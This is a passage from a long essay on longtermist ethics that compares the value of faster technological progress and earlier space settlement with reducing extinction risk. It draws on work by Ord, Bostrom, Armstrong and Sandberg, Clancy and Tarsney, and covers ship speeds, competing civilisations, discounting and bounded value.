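A civilisation that leaves later can reach more galaxies if its ships are faster. Ord shows that a ship that keeps up a constant fraction of the speed of light can get that same fraction as far as light can. Because volume depends on the cube of distance, a ship at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the galaxies. Increasing the speed by 1 per cent adds about 3 per cent more galaxies, so:

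delay that cancels the gain ≈ 3% ÷ (1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year) ≈ 165 million years

An improvement of one part in 16 million would make up for waiting a thousand years. Armstrong's resulting advice, given in the title of a 2013 LessWrong post, was to "take your time, then go very fast".

The speed at launch matters even more if ships coast. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) imagine tiny probes that land on an asteroid or planet in another galaxy, build copies of themselves, and send these on to other stars. After launch, a probe coasts for billions of years, and the expansion of space gradually slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. The table compares such probes with ones that somehow maintain their speed. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's because they include only bright galaxies.

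| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Share of reachable volume if probes keep up their speed | Share if they coast | Bright galaxies reached by coasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 116 million |
| 80% | 51% | 12% | 762 million |
| 99% | 97% | 65% | 4.1 billion |

Between the two fastest speeds, each extra 1 per cent of speed increases the number of reachable galaxies by about 8 per cent on average, enough to offset a delay of more than 400 million years.

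Braking is a large part of the difficulty, because machines in the home system can launch a probe, but the probe has to carry whatever it uses to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a nuclear fission rocket able to stop a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light would weigh about 31 tonnes when it began to brake. To stop the same payload from 99 per cent of light speed, a fission rocket would have to weigh nearly 500 times as much as the Earth, while an antimatter rocket would need to weigh about three kilograms.

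By their figures, antimatter rockets travelling at 99 per cent of light speed would put 36 times as many galaxies within range as fission rockets travelling at 50 per cent. A civilisation that could leave today with fission rockets would therefore reach more galaxies by waiting for antimatter, even if the wait were several billion years. This assumes that it survives the wait, and the risk that it doesn't is a far greater worry than the galaxies it would lose by waiting.

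Better engines can add only so much, since nothing travels faster than light. A ship travelling at 99 per cent of light speed could already reach 97 per cent of the galaxies that light can reach, so perfecting its engines would justify at most about another 165 million years of delay. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) suggests that the best speed is probably between 90 and 99 per cent of light speed, because the energy, shielding and braking a ship needs increase steeply above that.

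Whether it makes sense to wait for faster ships also depends on the distance. If we ignore the expansion of space, a ship travelling a billion light years at 91 per cent of light speed arrives 12 million years sooner than one travelling at 90 per cent. The same improvement saves only about 19 days on a trip to the nearest star beyond the Sun, a little over four light years away. A long wait for better engines therefore makes sense before a trip to a distant galaxy, but not before a trip to the nearest star.

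Nearby settlements can also help ships go further. Sandberg describes two groups racing to a destination 200 light years away. The richer group heads straight there at 83 per cent of light speed and takes 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55 per cent, so a direct trip would take 361 years. If it first spends about ten years settling nearby stars and gathering their energy, it can launch much faster ships and arrive 214 years after the start. Sandberg concludes that some nearby expansion is sensible even without a rival, because the extra energy makes greater speed possible later.

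A probe launched at half the speed of light would travel 86 per cent further if it stopped every billion years to use local resources and get back up to speed. This would increase the volume it could reach more than sixfold.

So "take your time" means that nobody should launch slow ships at distant galaxies just to be early. It doesn't require staying on Earth for a hundred million years. Faster technological progress would also bring better engines sooner, which is a fair argument for haste. But if all progress came a year earlier, ships of the same quality would leave a year earlier, and humanity would gain about one part in five billion of the reachable universe.

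### Racing other people

A year's delay loses humanity as a whole one part in five billion of the reachable universe, but a country or company racing against another could lose nearly everything through a short delay. If two groups with equally fast ships respect each other's claims, the one that leaves a day earlier reaches a galaxy a day earlier and claims it. Sandberg assumes that nobody could then take it by force.

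Even in such a race, a group travelling a billion light years should wait a year if that would make its ships faster by about a billionth of light speed. Sandberg therefore thinks that rational rivals might all wait until nobody could improve their ships any further. But then the richest group would win, since it could send faster ships to every target the others chose. A poorer group that foresaw this might launch early and in secret, or use all its energy on a few very fast probes. It might even launch probes that would probably fail, because it would otherwise be certain to lose.

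Each group therefore has a strong reason to hurry, even though humanity as a whole gains almost nothing if they all leave earlier. In the same way, a frightened government can launch a dangerous technology too soon.

Hanson has argued that competition would lead settlers to use more and more of the resources they found just to keep expanding. Sandberg is less worried about this because his ships go directly to very distant targets, which leaves few generations of settlers in which competition could build up, and because the energy for even extremely fast ships would come from a tiny part of the region they could reach. He is more worried about conflict, or about incentives to use resources too early. Nobody could control the settlers after they left, so any rules would have to be in place before then. If negotiating those rules took a thousand years, humanity would lose about one part in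 5.5 million of the reachable galaxies, which the rules could make up for by preventing a very small amount of waste.

### If someone else is coming

Alien civilisations could make delay much more expensive than the expansion of space does. Suppose that one or more of them are spreading towards us from every direction and would reach Earth in T years if we stayed at home. If we expand, we will meet them somewhere in between. Each year that we wait brings the meeting place closer to Earth, and if we ignore the expansion of space, the loss from a year's delay is:

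share lost per year = 3 ÷ T

The fraction of space lost to a year's delay doesn't depend on how fast we or the aliens travel. If the aliens would arrive here in a billion years, a year's delay loses about one part in 330 million of the space we could have had, about 16 times the loss from the universe's expansion alone. A year's delay would lose 1 per cent or more only if they would arrive within 300 years.

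Hanson and several colleagues have tried to estimate when we might meet such civilisations, which they call "grabby aliens". They argue that humanity appeared surprisingly early. Many stars will last for trillions of years, so most civilisations should arise long after ours if nothing prevents it. They explain this by suggesting that grabby civilisations will fill the universe fairly soon and leave no room for latecomers. On their estimate, we could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. If we use those figures for T, a year's delay loses between one part in 670 million and one part in 67 million. That is 8 to 80 times the loss in an empty universe, but still far less than the loss from even a slight increase in the risk of catastrophe.

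The argument from humanity's early arrival is open to dispute, because small red stars may be bad places for life, in which case we aren't especially early. But we also can't rule out expanding civilisations just because the sky looks empty. Ord points out that if a civilisation expanded at half the speed of light, it would already be halfway to Earth by the time we could see that it had started. If it expanded at nearly the speed of light, we would have almost no warning.

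Better evidence is that nobody has taken the Solar System. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes from about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if civilisations there had launched them at half the speed of light two billion years ago. At 99 per cent of light speed and with a five-billion-year start, the number is nearly 390 million. Apparently none has come, so either civilisations that settle other galaxies are very rare or something stops them from trying. If they are rare enough, we are not in a race with them, because the nearest is so far away that the expansion of space will separate us before we meet. But the same selection effect weakens this evidence, since humans would probably never have evolved if aliens had taken the Solar System long ago.

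Rivals could also reduce the loss from delay, because they might settle galaxies that we don't. Maxime Riché argues this in a 2025 LessWrong post, *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*. His main point, like MacAskill's about civilisations that might replace ours, is that human extinction would waste less than people usually suppose.

The figure of 84 per cent depends on a controversial theory of how to make decisions. A large enough universe may contain exact copies of us, far away but in the same situation. Riché assumes that we should treat our choices as settling what those copies do too. This gives extra weight to universes with many civilisations, because they contain more of our copies. Someone who considers only the direct effects of their own actions has no such reason to expect a crowded universe, and Riché accepts that his conclusion would then be mostly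 wrong.

If he is right, we would lose less from delay as well as from extinction. If we leave late and rivals take territory we would have settled, they will use it. Even a galaxy we can no longer reach may be easy to reach for others who live closer to it. The loss from a year of delay would then depend on whether those others would use the galaxies better or worse than we would.

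## Whether faster progress also brings the end of humanity closer

Settling space a year sooner adds a year of settlement only if the settlement doesn't also end a year sooner. Bostrom counted the lives that unused starlight could have supported, and when stars burn out doesn't depend on when settlement begins, so on his figures an earlier start is a pure gain. But if civilisation will eventually destroy itself, faster progress might bring forward both the settlement of space and civilisation's end.

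### Progress that runs out

Paul Christiano raised a version of this worry in 2014, in reply to the common argument that progress has made life much better so far, so more of it will keep doing good. He accepted the argument for people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. He even thought that society underestimates how much these people gain from growth, and he found it painful to end up disagreeing with the argument overall.

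Christiano objects that once progress levels off, life will be about as good whether people got there early or late. Like Max Daniel, he expects growth to run into physical limits. An economy growing at just 0.03 per cent a year, about a hundredth of the recent rate, would be 10¹³⁰ times larger in a million years, and the Milky Way has only about 10⁶⁸ atoms. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, he says, the nineteenth century would have been a lot more fun, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

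Christiano thinks that people create almost every danger that could permanently change humanity's course, because natural threats such as asteroids are so rare or slow. Progress gives people better ways to deal with these dangers, but it also brings the dangers forward at almost the same rate. Christiano had earlier defended growth against Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he still allows that it might do some good in the long run, but he thinks this matters far less than which kinds of progress come first.

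One reader objected that the timing of some dangers, such as a supervolcanic eruption or the arrival of an alien fleet, does not depend on technological progress, and that a more advanced civilisation has a better chance of surviving them. Christiano put the combined risk from such events below 0.01 per cent a year and called the effect small. The reader replied that if progress continues for another thousand years, there is about a 10 per cent chance that one of them will strike in that time.

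Christiano replied that the length of the period makes no difference. If humanity will eventually become safe, a year's extra progress cuts a thousand years of exposure to 999, or ten thousand to 9,999. Either way, humanity avoids one year's risk, which is 0.01 per cent. He also thought that preparing for these disasters directly would be cheaper. Speeding up all of the world's progress by 1 per cent for a year does about as much good as making that year's natural disasters 1 per cent less likely to destroy us, and the world spends very little on reducing that risk.

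Christiano is right that a 0.01 per cent risk is small compared with what people could do about man-made risks, but removing it would matter far more than an early start. If the future could last a billion years, removing that risk is worth 100,000 years of delay. Protection from natural disasters would then be a much better reason to hurry than the starlight lost by waiting. The true risk is probably lower, since our species has lasted about 300,000 years, and Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below one in a thousand per century. At that rate, a year's extra progress would still be worth up to 10,000 years of delay.

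### Three slices of the future

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Ord gives a precise way to compare these effects. Let v(t) be the value per year of everything that happens to humanity at time t. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve v(t) from now until humanity ends. An advancement of dt years moves the whole curve dt years to the left.

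The model assumes that we can add up value over time and that a good year counts equally whenever it comes. This fits the total view and several others, but not a view that judges the future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, because on that view the value of a year depends on what happens in all the others.

To see what an advancement does, divide the future into three slices:

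- A is the next dt years.
- B is everything after that, until humanity's original end.
- C is the dt years that would have followed if humanity had lasted slightly longer.

Without the advancement, humanity gets A and B. With it, people skip A and go straight to B. If the date of the end is fixed, they have time left over and get C as well. If the end moves earlier along with everything else, they get only B. For a small advancement, the change in total value is therefore:

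fixed end: C − A ≈ (v_end − v_now) × dt

moving end: −A ≈ −v_now × dt

Here v_now is the value of a year today, and v_end is the value of a year at the end. Suppose humanity has five centuries left, each better than the one before, and someone advances progress by a century.

| | Value of each century | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No advancement | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 150 |
| Advancement with a fixed end | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 200 |
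| Advancement with a moving end | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 140 |

If advancing progress by a century also brings the end of humanity a century closer, each century before the end is better than it would have been, but the total value is lower because people have skipped a century worth having and got nothing in exchange. In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving. You reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer good song.

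This conclusion changes if the present is bad overall. One reader thinks the suffering of animals on factory farms currently outweighs all the good in human lives, and expects progress to end factory farming. If so, v_now is negative, and skipping a year is an improvement even if humanity also ends a year sooner. Ord agreed that this could be correct, though it is very different from the usual case for progress.

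His examples of a fixed end include the death of the sun, an asteroid and a supervolcano. A moving end might be a man-made catastrophe, the early exhaustion of resources, or a slow build-up of bureaucracy and decadence. We can't determine from history which kind is more likely, because evidence that progress has improved people's lives doesn't show whether it will also shorten humanity's future. He thinks economists have missed the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever, so there is always another good year to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due.

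It is hard to tell whether faster progress would hasten some of the ways humanity could end. Tyler Cowen told Patel that a major war is unlikely in any given year but will happen if "the clock tick[s] for long enough". This suggests a risk that seems to depend on the passage of time rather than on growth. But Cowen also asked what will happen when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000, and faster progress would probably make that happen sooner.

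### A head start or a faster pace

An advancement gives humanity a fixed lead, whereas a lasting speed-up gives it a growing lead. If society permanently progressed 1 per cent faster, it would achieve in 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

The stakes are therefore much higher. Over a future of a million years, a 1 per cent speed-up adds about 9,900 years at the final level of value if the date of humanity's end is fixed. If faster progress brings the end closer, humanity still reaches all the same levels but spends about 9,900 fewer years at them in total.

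True speed-ups are probably rare, because someone else would usually have made the same breakthrough later. Farming made progress much faster, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world. Scholars disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened anyway if it hadn't started as it did. Ord suggests the phonetic alphabet as a better candidate for a true speed-up, since people seem to have invented it only once.

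Suppose that a new way of funding science makes all progress 1 per cent faster, and that others would have discovered it fifty years later anyway. Humanity gets half a year ahead of where it would have been, and then the gap stops growing, so the reform is an advancement. Jason Crawford objects that the rate of growth matters more than the number of years gained, but a higher rate that was coming anyway gains only a fixed number of years. Ord doubts that anyone could gain many, since an advancement of a full year might take as much effort as everyone in the world puts in over a year.

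### How likely a fixed end has to be

Someone who doesn't know which kind of end to expect can combine the two formulas. If q is the probability that the end is fixed, the expected effect of an advancement is:

q × (v_end − v_now) × dt − (1 − q) × v_now × dt = (q × v_end − v_now) × dt

It follows that an advancement is good in expectation if:

q > v_now / v_end

Ord gives the example that if humanity's final years will be ten times as good as the present, advancing progress is justified by a 10 per cent chance that the date of humanity's end is fixed, regardless of how fast we progress. If a year of settled space is worth a billion times as much as a year today, a one-in-a-billion chance is enough. On Bostrom's biological estimate, the local supercluster could hold more than ten trillion times as many people as are alive now, so a one-in-ten-trillion chance would be enough.

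*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, also recommends betting on a fixed end. It argues that most of the value is in futures with a fixed end, where speed helps, because a civilisation that destroys itself has probably not spread far, governed itself well or lasted long. The reply admits that the bet could fail if moving ends are 15 times as likely and futures with a fixed end are only ten times as valuable. The formula gives the same result, because q would be one in 16 and the final years would have to be worth more than 16 times as much as today's. But how long each future lasts is irrelevant to this bet, because the gain from an advancement depends on how good the final years are, not on how many years come before them.

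v_end could also be very low if humanity fills thousands of galaxies and then dwindles as the stars go out. Advancing everything would bring the decline forward too, so the extra year would come at the end, when life is worst. The best advancement would last until humanity reached its peak and then wear off, so that the extra year came at the peak. Ord says Bostrom's 2003 argument is about this kind of advancement. Settlers who arrive a year earlier get an extra year of starlight, and the stars don't fade any sooner.

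Such tiny values of q are enough only because, in the formula, an advancement can do very little harm. If the advancement also brings the end of humanity closer, humanity loses a single year of life as it is today. The formula leaves out the possibility that hurrying makes a catastrophe more likely.

### Why a longer future favours safety

Slices A and C are equally wide whether slice B lasts a thousand years or a billion. A longer future therefore doesn't make an advancement more valuable, unless it also makes the final years better. It does make reducing the risk of catastrophe more valuable, because that protects a share of the whole future. In this table, based on Ord's formulas, T is the length of the future and v_avg is the average value of a year in it.

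| Change | Effect on total value | Does the effect grow with T? |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement with a fixed end | (v_end − v_now) × dt | No |
| Advancement with a moving end | −v_now × dt | No |
| 1% speed-up with a fixed end | about 1% × (v_end − v_avg) × T | Yes |
| 1% speed-up with a moving end | about −1% × v_avg × T | Yes |
| Every year better by an amount g | g × T | Yes |
| Every year 1% better | 1% × v_avg × T | Yes |
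| Chance of survival multiplied by 1.01 | 1% × v_avg × T | Yes |

If value stays high and steady for most of humanity's future, v_end is close to v_avg, and the formulas give the same exchange rate between speed and safety as Bostrom's argument. But Ord's model also covers futures in which value rises and falls.

An advancement can compete with safety only if the final years are far better than the average year. Suppose that value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread outwards in every direction. The final years would then be four times as good as the average, so a one-year advancement would be worth four average years, or four billionths of the value of a billion-year future. If value instead grew by 2 per cent a year until the end, reaching every level a year sooner would make every year 2 per cent better. This would rival a large reduction in risk, but no civilisation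 could keep growing at that rate for anything like a billion years.

In a very long future, then, even a weak link between speed and danger can decide whether an advancement is good.

### Danger with two dates

Faster science could expose humanity to danger for longer by starting a dangerous period sooner without ending it sooner. Clancy (2023) considers this possibility in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. He assumes that biology will soon allow many more people to engineer deadly viruses, and that the danger will last until something outside ordinary science, perhaps advanced AI, transforms society. Each extra year of scientific progress then makes people healthier and richer, but also exposes them to another year of danger.

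Clancy estimates the size of the danger from a tournament in which 170 people forecast and debated threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the rest were experts on the threats. He calculates the yearly extinction risk that their answers imply, then asks how valuable the future after the dangerous period must be for faster science to do more harm than good.

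| Whose forecasts | Yearly risk of extinction | Faster science is harmful if the later future is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 to 91,000 years of today's world |
| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 470 years of today's world |

The ranges reflect two ways of modelling how science improves health. Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to expect less danger. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, and the fifth who were worst put it at 7 per cent.

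This choice matters a great deal if we expect humanity to stay on Earth for a few more centuries, but hardly at all if we take space settlement seriously. Clancy notes that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of colonising the galaxy could be worth more than a million years of today's world, far above every figure in the table. If the future could last a billion years, one extra year of danger at the superforecasters' rate means an expected loss of 1,600 years. Because settled space would be so valuable, even a tiny chance that humanity's end date is fixed is enough to favour speed, but a tiny risk of extinction is also enough to oppose it. The extinction risk counts for more because it threatens every year of the future.

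All this depends on which dates faster science would change:

| Start of the danger | End of the danger | Effect of a one-year advancement |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner | Same date | One more year of danger |
| Same date | Same date | No change |
| Sooner | Sooner | Same length of danger, but earlier |
| Same date | Sooner | One year less of danger |

Clancy considers the possibility that it is already too late to delay the danger by slowing science. Scientists may have published everything a terrorist needs, and AI may soon make that information usable. In that case, slowing science would only give up its benefits.

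He also finds some evidence that science could end the danger. Researchers tend to respond to threats to health, and about one in twenty scientific papers published after May 2020 related to covid. The experts in the tournament also seem to expect the danger to fade, as their forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1 per cent of humanity will fall from 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13 per cent later in the century. If science both creates the danger and ends it, an advancement makes the dangerous period come earlier without shortening it. A lasting speed-up would shorten it, which would reduce the total risk if the yearly risk stayed the same.

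### What supporters of progress can reply

The most promising reply to Ord is that an advancement skips some danger as well as some life. He accepts that this could make it good even if all later risks arrive sooner. A comment on his essay leads to an exact condition, if we assume that the chance of extinction depends only on humanity's current level of progress. Skipping a year is good if:

risk during that year × value of the future > value of that year

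A 0.1 per cent risk of extinction outweighs a one-year delay if the future is worth more than a thousand years like this one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for growth relies on faster progress shortening the time humanity is exposed to risk. This reduces state risk, which accumulates the longer humanity stays in a dangerous period, but not transition risk, which comes from the transition itself.

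Another reply is to discount the future. When someone on a progress studies forum asked how to answer Ord, one reader correctly suspected that he was using a discount rate of zero. Discounting the five-century example at 2 per cent a year, with each century's value counted at its start, makes the original future worth about 13 and the shorter one about 25. The advancement then looks excellent, even though it removes a good century and adds nothing.

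Ord finds this troubling because it amounts to taking from later people to benefit earlier ones. Discounting for the chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy a benefit is more reasonable, and a fairly low rate can reverse the conclusion. In the version of Clancy's model less favourable to science, faster science is still worthwhile on the superforecasters' figures if the discount rate for the later future is above about 0.05 per cent a year. On the experts' figures, the rate must be above 1.4 per cent. The lowest long-run rate in US government guidance, 1.1 per cent, falls between the two.

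One reader of Ord's essay described the argument that societies that stop advancing will decline, perhaps within decades. Decline would leave them more exposed to wars and natural disasters, and they might never recover. On this view, humanity has to keep advancing until it reaches a condition it can safely maintain. The reader didn't find the argument convincing overall, but no longer thought the case against general progress was obvious.

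Ord agrees that progress could be better than stagnation even if it eventually brings about humanity's end. But the argument that growth keeps society stable supports only as much growth as stability requires. If society is safest when the economy grows by 3 to 5 per cent a year, speeding growth up is good at 2 per cent but may be bad at 5 per cent.

If advancing everything is harmful but advancing some things is good, then advancing the rest must be even more harmful. Forethought's version of the essay says this might justify delaying science, technology and economic growth while encouraging moral and institutional progress. One reader doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of progress, because prosperity, democracy and liberal values strengthen one another. Cowen also expects them to go together. In his replies for Cato Unbound, he says good institutions are the best way to get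 both growth and stability, and he thinks improving institutions covers most of the cases that matter in practice. He concedes that growth and safety will sometimes conflict, and that his book has no solution for those cases.

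## Whether value and probability can be added up on this scale

The cosmic arguments for haste and for safety both assume that a life in a distant galaxy a billion years from now matters as much as a life today, and that a trillion such lives matter a trillion times as much. Both then multiply that value by a probability that nobody can measure. Someone who rejects any of these steps still has to choose between speed and safety, but would accept a very different amount of risk for a given gain in speed.

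### Counting later lives for less

Suppose we count each life for 1 per cent less for every year that passes before it begins. Settling space a year late then loses about 1 per cent of the value of settlement, instead of a billionth. If humanity will otherwise almost certainly survive, lowering the risk of catastrophe by p repays a delay of d years when:

d = p ÷ δ

Here δ is the yearly rate of pure time preference. When δ is 1 per cent, one percentage point of safety is worth only one year of delay, compared with 10 million years without discounting.

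| Pure time preference per year | Delay that one percentage point repays | Weight of a life 1,000 years from now | Weight of a life a million years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a billion-year future | 10 million years | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001% | 10,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 years | 99% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 37% | practically nothing |
| 1% | 1 year | 1 in 21,000 | practically nothing |

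Pure time preference therefore strengthens the case for haste over safety, but it also removes most of the reason to settle space. If settlers spread in every direction and their numbers grew with the cube of time, then at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year the discounted value of their settlements would peak about 300 years after departure. Ships travelling at a tenth of light speed would have gone only 30 light years by then. Both haste and safety lose nearly all of their astronomical importance compared with helping people now.

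Bostrom thought a little pure time preference would not change his conclusion, but the table suggests that the rate would have to be very low. Even 0.1 per cent a year makes a life a million years away practically worthless. A rate that falls over time would give the distant future more weight, but people who used one would keep changing their plans, because each year they would apply the high early rate again.

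Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference because they don't think when people are born affects how much they matter. A Roman official who discounted future lives at 1 per cent a year would have valued one life in his own time more than 400 million lives today.

Economists often use higher discount rates, mainly because they expect people to be richer in future, and richer people gain less from an extra pound. If γ is 1.5, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, and incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, even a government with no pure time preference should discount future income by about 3 per cent a year. This doesn't make future people's happiness worth less, so it gives no reason to discount the lives that Bostrom counts.

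*Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) surveys the arguments for and against pure time preference. One defence is that if all generations count equally and investments grow, people today may have to give up most of their income for their descendants. This is a serious worry about how much morality can demand, but we could answer it by limiting our duties instead of pretending that later people matter less. Another defence is that voters are impatient and governments should respect their wishes. But wanting my own benefits sooner is different from putting them ahead of other people's greater needs, and the future people who would lose out can't vote yet.

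A better defence appeals to special relationships. Parents may put their own children first without thinking that other children matter less, and perhaps we may favour the generations closest to us in the same way. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, because they depend on who is acting. Mogensen suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that philosophers may agree on a zero rate because they have neglected these reasons.

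Derek Parfit raised two objections to this defence. Putting your own children first doesn't entitle you to inflict grave harm on strangers, and concern for more distant people should level off above zero. Because of the second objection, a preference for our own children and grandchildren may be reasonable without restoring the case for haste. If everyone born more than a thousand years from now counts for a thousandth as much as we do, 10²³ people still count for as much as 10²⁰ of us. And since everyone that far away has the same weight, a year's delay again loses only about a billionth of the value of settlement.

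### If value levels off

Another way to avoid astronomical sums is to deny that twice as many good lives are always twice as good. Perhaps value has a ceiling, and a large, happy population is already close to it. For example, suppose that the value of a year, as a share of the most any year could have, is:

N ÷ (N + 10 billion)

Here N is the number of people alive, all with good lives. An Earth with 10 billion people reaches half of the maximum value, and one with 100 billion reaches 91 per cent. Filling the supercluster could add at most the remaining 9 per cent.

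A year's delay in settling space would then lose at most 9 per cent of one year's value, while extinction would lose all the value of every later year. If humanity could last a billion years either way, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth about 110 million years of delay, 11 times as much as before. With this kind of ceiling, there is still a strong case for safety but no longer one for haste.

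The ceiling might instead apply to all of history, so that long-lasting civilisations also reach it. Suppose that value levels off in the same way as the total number of people who have ever lived passes a trillion. About 100 billion have lived so far, so most of the possible value is still ahead and extinction would be a terrible loss. But lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth only about a thousand lives today. Without a ceiling, if the supercluster could hold 10²³ people for a billion years, the same reduction would be worth about 10²¹ lives. With the ceiling, safety would still be worth paying for, but it would have to compete with other good causes, and colonising space would add little value.

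If the total value of history has an upper limit, the value of saving people depends on how many others have lived elsewhere. If we learned that 10²⁰ happy aliens had lived in galaxies we will never see, humanity's survival would add almost nothing. It is hard to see why their happiness should make our extinction less tragic. Someone could avoid this problem by counting only humans, but would then need to explain why aliens' lives add no value.

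A limit on the value of happiness would count against expanding into space at all, and perhaps against survival, if suffering has no matching limit, as MacAskill and Assadi suspect.

### Universes that are too small or too large

The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested in 2014 that even someone who puts no limit on value might decide that our universe isn't worth all this concern. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but current cosmology suggests a limit of something like 10¹²⁰ operations, which could be disappointingly small to someone who cares about astronomical numbers.

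Dai imagines two people who don't yet know whether their universe is small or vastly larger, and think the odds are even. Tom holds the total view and Eve cares only about herself. They agree that Tom will give Eve $1 million if the universe is small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is larger. Eve likes the bet because she could win ten times as much as she could lose, and Tom likes it because money can do far more good in the larger universe.

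Now suppose Tom and Eve are two delegates in one person's moral parliament. The total view's delegates would have traded influence in small universes for more influence in large ones. We seem to live in a small one, so perhaps the other delegates should now decide, and we should stop caring about astronomical waste.

This would weaken the case for both haste and safety, except where they benefit people who matter on other views. The delegates representing people now alive would still want to protect them from an early death, whatever the size of the universe.

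But nobody ever made the bargain, so Dai's conclusion requires a theory of choice on which we should follow the policy we would have agreed to before learning the facts. He recognised that such a theory might be wrong. He still cared about astronomical waste, and the puzzle made him more doubtful about moral parliaments. Forbidding such trades, however, can lead to a choice that every delegate considers worse than some alternative. The puzzle seems a better reason to doubt our methods for handling moral uncertainty than to stop caring about humanity's future.

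In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a later post that restates the puzzle, Dai suggests that someone who holds the total view but rejects the bargain could instead look for sources of value beyond our universe. If any exist, humanity will probably have to survive a long time to find them, which favours safety over speed.

An infinite universe causes a different problem. If it already contains infinitely many happy people, adding another 10²³ leaves the total infinite. If we compare only totals, early settlement, survival and even saving a drowning child make the universe no better. Hardly anyone would accept this, so a sensible method has to compare the differences our choices make. As long as we can affect only a finite region, those differences are finite and Bostrom's arithmetic still works.

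This repair fails if our actions might produce infinite value. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a blog post defending the priority of existential risk, argues that any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number infinite. But a commenter pointed out that the same chance exists whatever we do, so every option has infinite expected value. If every option might also cause infinite suffering, we would have to subtract infinity from infinity, which has no definite answer.

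Someone could instead compare the probabilities of reaching an infinite good. That would favour safety, since extinction would end humanity's chance of reaching one, while a year's delay would barely affect it. But it would also make any finite benefit irrelevant next to the smallest change in that probability, so infinite value is of little help in weighing speed against safety.

### How far to trust the forecasts

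A simpler worry is that nobody knows enough about the distant future to let it dominate decisions today. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sees "no obvious analytical flaw" in Bostrom's claim about the size of the future and gives it some weight. But he thinks that specific predictions about space colonisation rest on little except speculation, and that it would be irrational to let them overwhelm everything else he believes. He still accepts that most of our impact may come from effects on future generations.

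His doubt applies to both sides of the exchange rate, because the number of people who could live in space cancels out. Doubts about the forecasts therefore weaken space as a reason for action more than they help settle whether we should hurry there.

Karnofsky also argues that, even if we accept the forecasts, it isn't clear what we should do about them. People who tried to do something tangible and useful, such as developing the steam engine, have often helped later generations in ways they could not have predicted. Karnofsky knows of few great benefits from people who acted on uncertain arguments about the far future. Tangible work also provides feedback, so people can learn when they are making mistakes.

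This is good practical advice, but the historical comparison may be unfair. Hardly anyone has deliberately tried to influence the distant future, and successful inventions are easier to remember than ones that looked useful but did harm. Steam engines also helped start the large-scale burning of fossil fuels. Karnofsky's argument gives some support to general progress, though for different reasons from the argument about wasted starlight. He also considers reducing the risk of global catastrophe a promising cause, but not clearly the best one.

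In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney tries to calculate how much unpredictability matters. He compares spending $1 million on public health work in poor countries, which he expects to provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on work to reduce existential risk.

To estimate how much a million-dollar grant could improve humanity's chance of survival, Tarsney supposes that if everyone in the world worked only on survival for the next thousand years, they could raise the chance of lasting that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, which is about two trillionths of all the work people will do over the thousand years. If every hour of work helps equally, the grant raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this far too pessimistic, since the first million dollars should do more good than the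 last.

The benefit also fades, because later events can cancel it. Humanity might survive this millennium because of the grant and then destroy itself in the next. Or humanity might die out without the grant, but another civilisation might later take its place. Let r be the yearly chance of such a cancelling event, and p the change in the chance of survival. Counting from a thousand years from now, the expected value of the grant is:

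p × the sum over all later years of (value on Earth + value per star × stars settled) × exp(−rt)

In Tarsney's main calculation, settlers start in 3022, spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and support 300 million people around each star. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, while the chance that the grant still makes a difference shrinks exponentially. He also considers a future in which humanity never leaves the Solar System. The table gives the value of the grant relative to the same spending on public health.

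| Yearly chance of a cancelling event | If humanity settles space | If humanity stays in the Solar System |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 times | 0.00001 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 times | 0.0001 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 times | 0.001 times |
| 1 in a million | 47 million times | 0.01 times |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion times | 1.2 times |

If humanity settles space, the grant is the better choice when the yearly chance is below about 1 in 7,400. If humanity stays in the Solar System, the chance has to be below about 1 in 83 million, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. But if the grant improved the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and life in the Solar System became 100 times as valuable as today, a yearly chance of almost 1 in 170 would be low enough. So the case for safety doesn't require settling space, but it depends heavily on settlement under cautious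 assumptions.

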